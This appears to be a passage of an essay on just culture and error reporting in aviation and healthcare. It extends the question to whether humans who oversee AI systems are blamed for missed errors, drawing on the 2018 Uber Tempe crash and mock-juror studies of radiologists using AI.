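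Now suppose the hospital requires anaesthetists to read the label aloud before drawing up a drug, and he stopped doing so months ago because he was sure he knew where each vial was. Marx would call this at-risk behaviour and recommend coaching. An assessor using Reason's tree would ask whether he knowingly violated a safe procedure. If he did, and the procedure was workable, the assessor would class it as a "possible reckless violation" before reaching the substitution test, so it wouldn't formally help him that his colleagues had stopped reading labels too.

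The assessor might still avoid this result, since Reason recognised that people can come to take a routine shortcut without consciously deciding to. Under the older NHS guide, the colleagues' habit would have helped the anaesthetist directly, because a protocol that everyone ignores is not "in routine use". The same shortcut could therefore lead to coaching, possible discipline or no individual action, depending on which document the hospital had adopted.

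Another difficulty is that the colleagues had all just admitted knowing the vials were easy to confuse, and recklessness involves consciously disregarding a risk. It would be absurd to call the whole department reckless for working with the drugs it was given, but an assessor who wanted to argue this could cite their frank discussion as evidence.

### Do assessors agree?

Spanish researchers tested whether people classify the same behaviour in the same way (Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues, 2026, *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*). They showed short animated films of safety incidents to 449 people, of whom 318 worked in healthcare and the rest included journalists and representatives of patient associations. Each participant watched two of the seven films and, before any group discussion, classified what the characters did as honest error,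 at-risk behaviour or reckless behaviour.

Participants' answers matched the researchers' classification 48.4% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing among three categories. Agreement was highest for behaviour the researchers considered reckless (67.4%), followed by honest error (48.3%) and at-risk behaviour (46.0%).

These figures probably understate how well people would classify everyday cases, because the researchers deliberately chose behaviour near the boundaries. The reference classification was also the research team's own consensus, so a participant who disagreed with it was not necessarily wrong. But an employer is most likely to need a sorting procedure for borderline cases. It also can't easily solve the problem by choosing assessors from a particular profession. Lorenzo and colleagues found no significant difference between groups that had watched the same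 films in how often they matched the reference classification.

People may agree on which considerations matter but start from different ideas of what is normal. *Just Culture's shifting "line in the sand"*, by Sam Cromie of Trinity College Dublin, describes research among aircraft maintenance staff at one company. In one scenario, a junior technician called George uses an unapproved tool and causes $200,000 of damage. Staff could choose any response from no discipline to dismissal.

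Other facts count in George's favor. The company kept only one correct tool, and he would have had to wait an hour for it. He had often seen senior colleagues use the unapproved tool, and his manager had just told him that the job had better be finished soon. Cromie found that staff generally reasoned in line with just culture, but their starting level of discipline varied by site, region, role and experience. Operational staff were more punitive than managers, which suggests that a panel of peers won't always be more lenient.

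### Knowing how it ended

An assessor usually knows whether anyone was hurt. This can lead to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly. It can also lead to hindsight bias, which makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was.

In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the anaesthetic care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

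PSNet's interview with Marx suggests that hospitals have the same problem. He described a culture of "no harm, no foul", in which managers pursued the last person to touch an injured patient but overlooked similar conduct when the patient was fine. He proposed judging the quality of people's choices and ignoring the result. That is the right principle, but the 1991 experiment suggests that people can't follow it just by trying. An organisation could withhold the outcome from the peers who apply the substitution test, if they don't already know it.

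The EU legislators also recognised the problem of hindsight, though for officials who analyse safety reports. In the preamble to Regulation 376/2014, they wrote that member states should not prosecute these officials for decisions that later prove wrong but were appropriate on the information available at the time. A pilot would presumably want the same consideration. Lorenzo and colleagues left fatal outcomes out of their films so that the severity of the harm would not distort people's judgements. Real assessors may well disagree more than the participants did.

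### Who gets to draw the line?

Dekker thought better questions would not solve the problem. He held that culpability results from how people describe an act afterwards and "does not inhere in the act". Answering Reason's questions therefore requires further judgements. Calling a departure from procedure a "violation" already implies that the rule was right and the worker was wrong. Training that counts as deficient in one place may be above the industry standard in another.

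Dekker used the example of a British heart surgeon in New Zealand whom prosecutors charged with manslaughter after three patients died. Investigators could see a crime, but also a hospital with poor quality control, where the surgeon said he had to operate with medical students instead of regular junior staff. Each account leads to a different response, and Dekker thought the important question was who has the power to choose between them.

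Dekker considered several candidates to judge incidents and found problems with each. A prosecutor who works within the industry's regulator would understand the job, but the regulator might want to blame an individual to hide its own failings. A professional disciplinary board might sacrifice a member to protect the profession's reputation. Inside an organisation, he recommended that a separate safety department handle the incident, with advice from the person's peers, because the line manager may not be the best person to deal with it first. Flight Safety Foundation quotes him as calling advice to sort behaviour into the three categories "really quite useless", since somebody still has to choose the category and gains power by doing so.

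Defenders of the line between honest error and recklessness reasonably reply that somebody has to decide when to remove a dangerous person from the job. As Reason pointed out, a reckless person's colleagues are among those most likely to get hurt. A written procedure at least lets people challenge the decision. For example, an anaesthetist can argue that the panel skipped the substitution test, but would struggle to dispute a manager's general impression.

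The two sides are closer than they first appear. Dekker objected only to guidance that treats a clear line as sufficient, not to judging culpability. Reason wanted a "jury" of peers to decide the hardest questions, and never claimed that the tree would give automatic answers. The studies support Dekker's view that the categories are unstable, particularly the middle one, but they don't show that assessors would agree more without a procedure.

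### Restorative just culture

In Dekker's alternative, restorative just culture, people first ask who was hurt, what they need, and whose responsibility it is to meet that need. In the case of the wrong vial, the patient may need an explanation and an apology, the anaesthetist may need support, and everyone who uses the drawer needs vials they can tell apart. The hospital would have to name someone to provide each.

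Dekker still wanted people to be accountable, but he wanted accountability to focus on what should change and who must change it, rather than on punishing someone for what they did. The anaesthetist would be accountable by giving a full account of the mistake and helping to prevent the next one. Dekker thought blame might make people less accountable in this sense, because they would say less. He therefore proposed abolishing financial and professional penalties after incidents, including suspension.

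This approach works best when everyone involved wants to put things right. It is less clear what an organisation should do about someone who tells the whole story, apologises and then does the same dangerous thing again. If that person is a clinician, a harmed patient might reasonably need them to stop treating people. Somebody would then have to decide whether that need was justified, which brings back much of the original problem.

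The NHS has combined the two approaches. The Social Partnership Forum, which brings together NHS employers and unions, points to Mersey Care, an NHS trust that has adopted a restorative just and learning culture. NHS England now tells managers to consider Dekker's three questions before using the *Being fair tool*. A manager who does so thinks about what the anaesthetist needs before asking whether he did anything wrong.

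## Does protecting reporters bring more reports and safer work?

Protecting people who report errors makes work safer only if they report more as a result, their organisation fixes what they report, and the fixes prevent harm. There is fairly good evidence that protection brings more reports. It is much harder to show that organisations act on them, or that fewer people get hurt.

### Danish reports before and after the law changed

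Danish air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the country's new aviation law took effect and 980 in the year after, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists.

Most of the increase came from kinds of events that controllers had not reported before. The 15 earlier reports all seem to have been about losses of separation, when two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Reports of these roughly tripled, to between 40 and 50. Investigators learned from the other 930 or so reports about problems they would otherwise have missed, which was the purpose of the law. But those reports don't show how much more willing controllers had become to report the same kind of event.

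Immunity was also only one of several changes. The law made it an offence not to report. Naviair's managers wrote to every controller, and its investigators held briefings where controllers could raise worries about confidentiality and punishment. Naviair also set up a new investigation department and let controllers file reports electronically. A controller who reported for the first time that year may have trusted the immunity, feared the penalty for not reporting, or found the form easy to use.

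Danish pilots already reported without protection, so their figures make a better comparison. Denmark told an international aviation conference in 2003 that pilots' reports had risen by more than 75% since the change. The duty to report was new for them too, so the same doubt applies. The increase lasted, though. Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, counted an average of about 3,700 reports a year from all of Danish aviation up to March 2007, slightly more than in 2002.

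In 1997, before the law was passed, the freedom-of-information act forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal what was in its reports. Airlines complained, accident investigators stopped sharing extra information with the authority, and in 1998 the authority received half as many reports as in 1996, according to Christensen. Reporting was voluntary throughout, so a change in the duty to report can't explain the drop. In the Netherlands, controllers' reports fell by 50% after a prosecution, as Moxon reported for FlightGlobal. These are only two cases, but both suggest that people report less when they lose confidence in how others will use their reports.

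### More reports across Europe, with patchy protection

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) reviewed the first five years of Regulation 376/2014. The EU's central database received just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019.

Air traffic was growing during those years, and the regulation required many companies to set up reporting systems for the first time. The number of voluntary reports would have been a better sign of trust, since nobody has to file them. But most national authorities did not separate voluntary from mandatory reports in their databases, so the Commission could not count each kind.

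Many of the protections were incomplete. The Commission found that 11 member states had not designated the national body that is supposed to hear staff complaints, and it opened infringement cases against them. It could not establish whether every company had adopted internal rules on just culture. Removing names from reports did not always hide who was involved, especially at small firms.

Reporting therefore increased while the promised protection was only partly in place. The duty to report may have caused most of the increase, or reports might have risen further if every country had followed the rules. The Commission's report does not compare countries with and without a complaints body, which would have helped to settle this.

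### Better-led hospital units recorded more errors

Amy Edmondson found more drug errors in hospital units with good leadership than in others, the opposite of what she expected. Her 1996 study *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, which Psych Safety summarises under the same title, covered eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reviewing charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential written reports. The errors they found that had harmed patients, or could have, ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days across the units.

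Edmondson separately surveyed the 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied. Units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly also had more detected errors, with a rank correlation of 0.74. A correlation of 1 would mean that the eight units ranked in the same order on both measures. The link became slightly stronger when Edmondson accounted for how ill the patients were, so sicker patients did not explain it.

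Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report mistakes. Two further results support it. Among errors found only through voluntary reports, the correlation with coaching was 0.79, but among those also found in chart reviews it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. A second researcher, who knew nothing about the error rates or the survey, also visited all eight units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. This ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit clearly out of place. In the most open unit, the nurse manager considered a "nonpunitive environment" essential. In the most authoritarian one, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager had made her feel "on trial".

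Eight units is a very small sample. When Edmondson asked staff directly whether their unit held mistakes against them, their answers correlated less strongly with error rates (0.44), and the correlation was not statistically significant. She also acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors that were detected, so she could not tell whether the open units were safer.

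Her study examined managers' behavior, not the effect of formal protection. It suggests that a hospital with an excellent policy could still get few reports from a unit whose manager humiliates people. Senior managers who looked only at the number of reports might then praise that unit for its safety record.

### What a rising number of reports can mean

Suppose caseworkers in a benefits office approve 10,000 AI recommendations a year. In the first year, 200 of those approvals are wrong and the caseworkers report 20 of them. The office then promises not to punish honest errors, and the next year it receives 60 reports. This could have happened in at least two ways:

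| | Wrong approvals | Share that caseworkers report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First year** | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| **Second year, if the work became safer** | 150 | 40% | 60 |
| **Second year, if the work became more dangerous** | 600 | 10% | 60 |

The manager sees 60 reports in both versions. In the safer one, people trust the promise, and the office uses their reports to prevent some errors. In the more dangerous one, the promise has changed nothing, but a software update has tripled the number of bad recommendations that get through.

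An audit could help tell the two apart. If auditors recheck a random 1,000 files each year and catch every error, they should find about 20 wrong approvals in the first year. In the second year they should find about 15 if the work became safer and about 60 if it became more dangerous. A rise from 20 to 60 would be hard to miss, but a fall from 20 to 15 could easily be chance, so the office would need a larger sample or several years of audits to show that it had improved.

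GAIN Working Group E advised organisations to see any increase in reporting as a healthy sign. That is reasonable just after an organisation introduces protection, when people are likely to report more of what was already happening, but it is too generous as a general rule. The Swiss aviation regulator, FOCA, recorded another rise in losses of separation in 2024. It attributed this partly to more reports from controllers at Zurich airport and partly to a new category for aircraft that fly too close behind a larger one and risk hitting its turbulence. The number rose even without the new category, so the regulator could not attribute the whole increase to a change in counting.

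The number of reports can also rise while the reporting rate falls. Healthcare facilities in Pennsylvania filed 326,672 reports in 2025, 3.6% more than in 2024, according to the state's Patient Safety Authority (2026). But the preliminary reporting rate for hospitals and surgical facilities fell, presumably because they had treated more patients. The Authority warned that year-to-year changes may come from differences in reporting rather than a broader shift in safety.

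### How hospitals respond to mistakes today

American hospitals have had two decades to adopt just culture, but many of their staff still don't think they are treated fairly. In the 2024 safety culture survey by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), 64% of respondents said that leaders treated staff fairly after mistakes, supported them and emphasised learning. The other 36% did not all feel badly treated, since respondents could also answer neutrally. AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores* compares the 64% with the 80% who said that their supervisors addressed safety concerns and didn't encourage shortcuts.

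The survey had 284,036 respondents in 445 hospitals, but AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database* contains only results that hospitals chose to submit, so it does not represent the whole country. Hospitals proud of their safety culture may be more likely to take part. AHRQ planned to collect newer results in June 2026, according to HASC's *June 1 to 19 Share Your SOPS Hospital Survey Results* (2026).

ECRI, a patient safety charity, and the Just Culture Company, which David Marx founded, analysed two decades of these surveys and reached a similar figure of 60%. They also compared 12 industries and found that healthcare was among the least punitive towards human error, while aviation, policing and emergency medical services were among the most punitive. The aviation result is surprising, given how much legal protection the industry offers. One possible explanation is that the law protects a pilot's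 report but does little about how a supervisor treats the pilot day to day.

The ICE Community adds that, according to the same researchers, punitive responses can improve by as much as 35% in a year at organisations committed to just culture. That figure is the best result, not the average, and the Just Culture Company has a commercial interest in the approach.

There is little independent research on such programmes. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, a systematic review from 2026, covered 44 studies of how healthcare organisations respond when something goes wrong. None followed staff over time with reporting, willingness to report or speaking up as a main outcome. Five looked at other safety measures, such as the quality of incident reviews, but in ways too different to combine. A 2025 review, *Adverse event reporting and patient safety*, favours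 just culture as a way to increase reporting, but calls for standard measures to evaluate it. Without them, hospitals that announce success may be measuring different things.

Mersey Care, an NHS trust that adopted a restorative approach in 2016, is one of the few organisations with a published evaluation. Kaur, de Boer and colleagues (2019) interviewed its staff and compared its costs, suspensions and absences before and after the change. They found fewer suspensions and dismissals and more reports of adverse events, and estimated that the trust saved about 1% of its total costs. The results are encouraging, but Dekker himself and two of the trust's executives co-wrote the study. The study also had no similar trust for comparison, so other changes at Mersey Care could explain some of the improvement.

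### Do organisations act on reports?

The inspector general of the US health department, known as HHS OIG, traced what hospitals did about 266 cases in which care had harmed a Medicare patient. Its reviewers had already found these cases themselves, so they did not depend on the hospitals to disclose them. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* came out in July 2025, and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the detailed figures:

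- Hospitals had no record of 49% of the events in their incident reporting or surveillance systems, and for another 16% the inspector general could not tell.
- They had recorded the remaining 94 events, and the inspector general had enough information to follow up 48 of these.
- Hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48.
- They had made changes after 11 of them, such as training staff or monitoring patients more closely.

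If those 48 events were typical, hospitals recorded and acted on only about one in ten of the harm events in the sample. Better protection for staff could get more events recorded, but it would not make anyone investigate them.

Protecting reporters might not even help much with recording events. When hospitals explained why they had missed an event, the most common reason was that staff had not considered it harm (46% of missed events), followed by the hospital not normally recording such events (18%). Staff may be reluctant to tell a government inspector that they were afraid, so fear could still have played a part. But a nurse who regards an infection as a normal complication won't report it, however safe she feels. Hospitals also used reviews of medical records or real-time monitoring of patients to find most of the events they did record, and neither method requires anyone to admit a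 mistake.

European aviation has a similar problem with follow-up. The Commission found that every national authority had a process for analysing reports, but some analysed them in much less depth than others. Authorities blamed unclear requirements and a lack of resources. Some said that collecting and processing reports left little time for analysis. Where that is true, additional reports could make the analysis worse.

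Reports can still lead to useful changes when somebody looks for patterns in them. Danish reports revealed many runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. The authority launched a broad safety campaign in autumn 2002. Its analysis showed that the problem mostly involved leisure pilots at a single airport, which had a complicated layout and many training flights. Christensen gives the number of reported incursions in Danish private flying for each year:

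| 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 52 | 31 | 18 | 9 |

Reported incursions more than doubled in the first full year after the campaign began, probably because pilots had learned what an incursion was and that they should report it, rather than because they had become more careless. The later fall looks like a real improvement, because the total number of Danish aviation reports stayed high and pilots had no obvious reason to stop reporting this problem. But Christensen does not say how many private flights there were each year, and leisure pilots may have lost interest in reporting once the campaign was over.

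### Does safety improve?

Europe's accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 accidents per million flights after Regulation 376/2014 took effect. The Commission compared this fall with an estimate of the rate without the regulation, which assumed a constant trend from late 2015. Taken at face value, the comparison would mean that the regulation greatly reduced accidents.

But the Commission noted that the accident rate had been falling continuously since 2014, before the regulation applied. It said it could not be certain how many accidents there would have been without the regulation. The parts of the aviation safety system are so closely linked that isolating the effect of reporting would be extremely difficult. The Commission concluded only that the regulation had "likely made a certain contribution".

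The history of aviation shows why it is so hard to tell how much of a safety improvement came from reporting. The 1974 crash near Dulles that led to NASA's reporting system also led the FAA to require airliners to carry equipment that warns the crew when they are too close to the ground. Pilot training, aircraft and air traffic control have all improved since then too. If fewer airliners now fly into mountains, reports of confusing clearances may have helped, but the warning equipment also did.

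Safety can also improve while reporting does not. FlightGlobal reported that an independent study for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, in the years after two major accidents in 2001 and 2002 found that air traffic management safety had improved in every respect except the rate of incident reporting and data sharing. A Eurocontrol official blamed the poor reporting on the lack of just-culture protection in most European countries. The study relied at least partly on how well countries complied with safety requirements, which is not the same as counting collisions. Even so, its findings are a reason not to credit reporting with every improvement in aviation safety.

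In healthcare, the HHS inspector general's reviewers measure harm without relying on staff reports, by looking for it in a sample of Medicare patients. They found harm in 27% of hospitalised patients in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*. Hospitals became much better at noticing harm over roughly the same period. They missed 86% of events in the inspector general's 2012 study and 49% in the 2025 study, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*.

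The two capture figures may not be fully comparable, since the later one includes events that hospitals found by reviewing records and monitoring patients. The inspector general also considered only 43% of the 2018 cases preventable, which limits how much even a perfect reporting system could reduce the total. But if recording more events were enough to make patients much safer, the harm rate should probably have fallen by more than two percentage points. The low number of investigations may explain why it didn't.

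More recent figures look better. *New report shows improvements patient safety and workforce resilience* (AHA, 2025) presents an analysis by the American Hospital Association and Press Ganey, a survey company. The analysis found that staff perceptions of safety culture had recovered, patients felt safer, and important safety outcomes had improved. A better safety culture may have caused some of this, but a hospital with enough nurses would probably score well on all of these measures, whatever its policy on honest errors.

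A more convincing study would introduce protection for reporters in some hospitals a year or two before others, and have outside reviewers check patient records for harm at all of them. The reviewers' count would not rise merely because staff were more willing to report, and the hospitals still waiting for protection would show how much safety was changing for other reasons.

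## Are people who oversee AI blamed for what they miss, and does it silence them?

Extending just culture to overseers of AI only makes sense if they have a reason to fear reporting their mistakes, and some do. After a fatal crash in 2018, Arizona prosecuted the person supervising a self-driving car but not the company that built it. In one experiment, people judged a radiologist more harshly for rejecting an AI result that was right than for accepting one that was wrong. But other findings suggest that people blame organisations, and evidence that overseers are blamed does not show that they keep quiet as a result.

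### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat of a Volvo that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing its self-driving system and employed her to watch the road and take over if the system failed. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

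The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to then wait one second before braking, in case the alarm was false and to give the driver time to take over. After that, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, and by then it couldn't.

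Vasquez looked down for about five seconds, looked up about a second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and video from inside the car showed her looking down for nearly a third of the trip. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers disputed this, saying the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on a company phone.

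An attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time, by the NTSB's estimate.

### What the investigators found about Uber

Vasquez was the last safeguard partly because Uber had removed others. The Volvo came with an emergency braking system, which Uber switched off during self-driving tests. Its radar and the radar in Uber's system could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

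About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to make notes on the system's behaviour. It gave both jobs to one person after installing a tablet that made the notes easier to enter. With one person per car, Uber could test more cars at once.

The drivers regularly encountered jaywalkers, but Uber only later changed the software to consider that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk might be trying to cross. The test division had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its cars had cameras pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

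The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It described Vasquez's distraction as deliberate, but also as a typical effect of supervising automation. It noted that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures and get worse as the system becomes more reliable.

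### Who was prosecuted

The NTSB doesn't assign legal fault, so its list of causes did not determine who would face charges. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. That county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". In her letter, she mentioned a thorough review of the evidence but didn't explain her conclusion. She wrote it eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. She sent the case back for a decision about the driver and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver "would or should have seen".

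Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because sending her out without a second employee made an eventual crash inevitable. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

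Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. As Fortune (2018) pointed out, the settlement removed the chance that a civil case would set a precedent on who is liable.

Tempe has become the standard example of what Elish called a moral crumple zone. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin calls Vasquez a "liability sponge" and attributes her distraction to attention fading during passive monitoring. The outcome partly supports this argument, because the NTSB found serious failings at Uber but only the driver was convicted. However, fading attention better explains why a driver watching the road would miss a pedestrian than why a driver would have a television show playing.

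A just culture might not have protected Vasquez either. Uber banned phone use at the wheel, and an assessor using Reason's decision tree would probably ask whether Vasquez had recklessly violated that rule. The case shows that an overseer can carry the criminal blame alone, but it is weaker evidence that people punish overseers for honest errors, which is what the caseworker in the benefits office would worry about.

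### Mock jurors and the missed brain bleed

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment on how people judge an overseer who was doing the job and still missed something. A team led by Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at the university, had more than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists facing lawsuits. One had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest.

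The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In the others, the radiologist had used an AI system that either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the system made mistakes. Everyone then decided whether the radiologist was liable. The results for four versions of the brain case were:

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
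|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed the bleed too, and participants learned how often its all-clear results were wrong | About a third |
| The AI found the bleed, and the radiologist disagreed | Nearly three-quarters |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so the differences in how participants judged the radiologist come from what the AI did and what they knew about it. They judged the radiologist much more harshly for contradicting a correct AI system. They were somewhat more lenient when the radiologist agreed with a mistaken one, especially when they knew that the system was fallible. Bernstein suggested that people tend to think of AI as "magic", and said that learning its error rates also made them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it.

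This is fairly reassuring for the caseworker who approved a wrong recommendation. Their position is like that of the radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed, though half of the participants still held that radiologist liable. It is less reassuring for anyone whose job is to overrule the system when it seems wrong, because some overrides will be mistakes, and people judge those mistakes most harshly. Some hospitals' image archives keep the AI's findings permanently, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so a patient's lawyer might be able to prove years later that the radiologist disagreed with the AI.

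How the radiologist works can also affect the verdict. In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about the same missed bleed, which the AI had correctly flagged. 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had looked first without the AI and then again with it.

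The second radiologist may have looked more careful because they had formed an independent opinion. A hospital could adopt this routine to protect its staff, but it would take longer, and the experiment doesn't show that reading a scan twice reduces missed bleeds.

### The same treatment, with and without the AI's support

Another experiment compared doctors who gave the same treatment with and without an AI system's backing. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated an American study, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), and extended it to Germany. German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the researchers recruited German doctors as well as members of the public in both countries.

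Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed by her chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. When the doctor gave the unusual dose, the average ratings were:

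| Participants | The AI recommended the unusual dose | The AI recommended the standard dose |
|---|---|---|
| **US public** | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| **German doctors** | About 6.1 | 5.31 |
| **German public** | 4.80 | 4.73 |

The patient received the same dose and came to harm in both columns. American participants and German doctors still thought the decision more reasonable when the doctor had followed the AI. The German public's ratings did not differ significantly between the two columns, but the public did rate a doctor who gave the standard dose more highly when the AI had recommended it.

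Htin describes a catch-22 in which people blame caseworkers for ignoring the system if they override it and for enforcing its bias if they don't. Both can happen, but these experiments suggest that overriding is often riskier. Participants also seemed somewhat lenient. Every average rating was above 4, the middle of the scale, so they leaned towards accepting that a careful doctor could have done the same.

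The studies all asked people to judge the doctor, but none asked them to divide responsibility among the doctor, the hospital and the company that made the AI. Someone who thought the hospital deserved most of the blame could only express this by going easier on the doctor. Unlike the participants, real jurors would hear expert evidence and discuss the case with each other.

Radiologists expect to carry much of the responsibility. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible if an AI system caused harm, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

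### When people blame the organisation

American workers surveyed in 2026 were much less inclined to blame individuals. TRADESAFE, a supplier of workplace safety equipment, polled 514 people in industries such as manufacturing, construction and warehousing. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) reports that respondents read about a safety procedure containing a mistake. Depending on the version, a person had written the procedure, AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, or AI had drafted it and nobody had checked it.

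When the unchecked draft led to a serious injury, 56% blamed the company's leaders or its safety department, and only 9% blamed the employee who handled the document. This is the clearest evidence that people don't automatically blame whoever was closest to the error.

But nobody oversees an unchecked draft. The reviewed draft is closer to the caseworker's situation, and there the share of people blaming leaders or the safety department fell to 39%. The drop may mean that more people blamed the reviewer, the AI or nobody in particular. If more blamed the reviewer, adding a human check would protect the company's leaders by shifting blame to the person doing the checking, much as Elish described.

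The respondents were also workers, who may sympathise with a colleague more than a manager or prosecutor would. Only 18% knew of a formal policy at their workplace on who was accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety documents, so few could say what would happen to them in practice.

Records of real incidents suggest that often nobody formally answers for the harm. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports. Only 48 had a report tagged as a response, meaning that someone, such as the system's developer or the organisation using it, had publicly acknowledged the incident. Many incidents involving major technology companies drew few or no formal responses, even when the same company had built and used the system.

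This makes the Tempe prosecution look unusual, but it doesn't show that overseers usually escape blame. Richards and colleagues classified incidents by developer, deployer and the groups harmed, not by what happened to the person supervising the system. News reports would also miss most of the consequences a caseworker might fear, such as a warning from a manager or a poor appraisal.

### Does blame lead to silence?

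There is reasonably good evidence that people blame overseers, at least when an overseer rejects correct advice. The same studies provide no evidence that blame makes overseers report less. The doctors in the experiments were fictional, so the researchers could measure how harshly people judged them but not how a real doctor would respond to blame.

Fear of blame could discourage overseers from overriding the AI. A radiologist who knew about the mock-juror results might agree with the system despite having doubts, because it seemed safer. An employer could mistake this for automation bias, because the log would contain the same approval whether the radiologist trusted the system too much or was protecting themselves. Training the radiologist to be more sceptical won't help if they already have doubts but are afraid to act on them.

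Fear could also stop overseers from reporting mistakes afterwards. The experiments may offer only limited reassurance about this. People judge wrong approvals, the hardest errors to detect, less harshly than wrong overrides, but the radiologist in the experiment had examined the scan. A caseworker who reports last week's mistake has to admit to approving a file without properly reading the payslips, and people may be much less forgiving of that.

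Uber's test programme is the closest real example. The NTSB found that Uber encouraged its drivers to report their own violations and those of their colleagues. But Uber put phone use in its most serious disciplinary category, for which the stated penalty was dismissal, so drivers had an obvious reason not to admit to it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used video recordings to identify 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule, then retrained nine and dismissed nine.

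Even so, some people did speak up, since Uber said it usually checked the recordings only after someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB does not say how many drivers reported themselves, so we cannot tell how many the penalty deterred. Uber's decision to put one person in each car may have mattered as much as the penalty, because it removed the colleague most likely to notice violations. Earlier on the night of the crash, Vasquez was alone in the car when she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, without incident, on the same stretch of road where she later hit Herzberg.

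The charge against Vasquez could have discouraged other safety drivers from reporting, as a prosecution apparently did among Dutch air traffic controllers. But the NTSB finished its investigation ten months before the charge, so it could not have observed such an effect.

Employees who hide their use of AI are a different problem. Someone who secretly writes a report with a chatbot may be afraid of looking lazy or breaking a company rule. An overseer's employer already knows about the AI because it assigned the overseer to check it, but the overseer might want to hide that they didn't check it properly.

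After the crash, Uber put two people in each car again and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The cameras also alert a supervisor, and Uber said it used them for coaching. They can detect a distracted driver whether or not the driver admits it. A similar camera in the benefits office might show that the caseworker had a payslip open on the screen, but not whether they had compared it with the AI's figures.

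## Which mistakes by AI overseers should count as honest errors?

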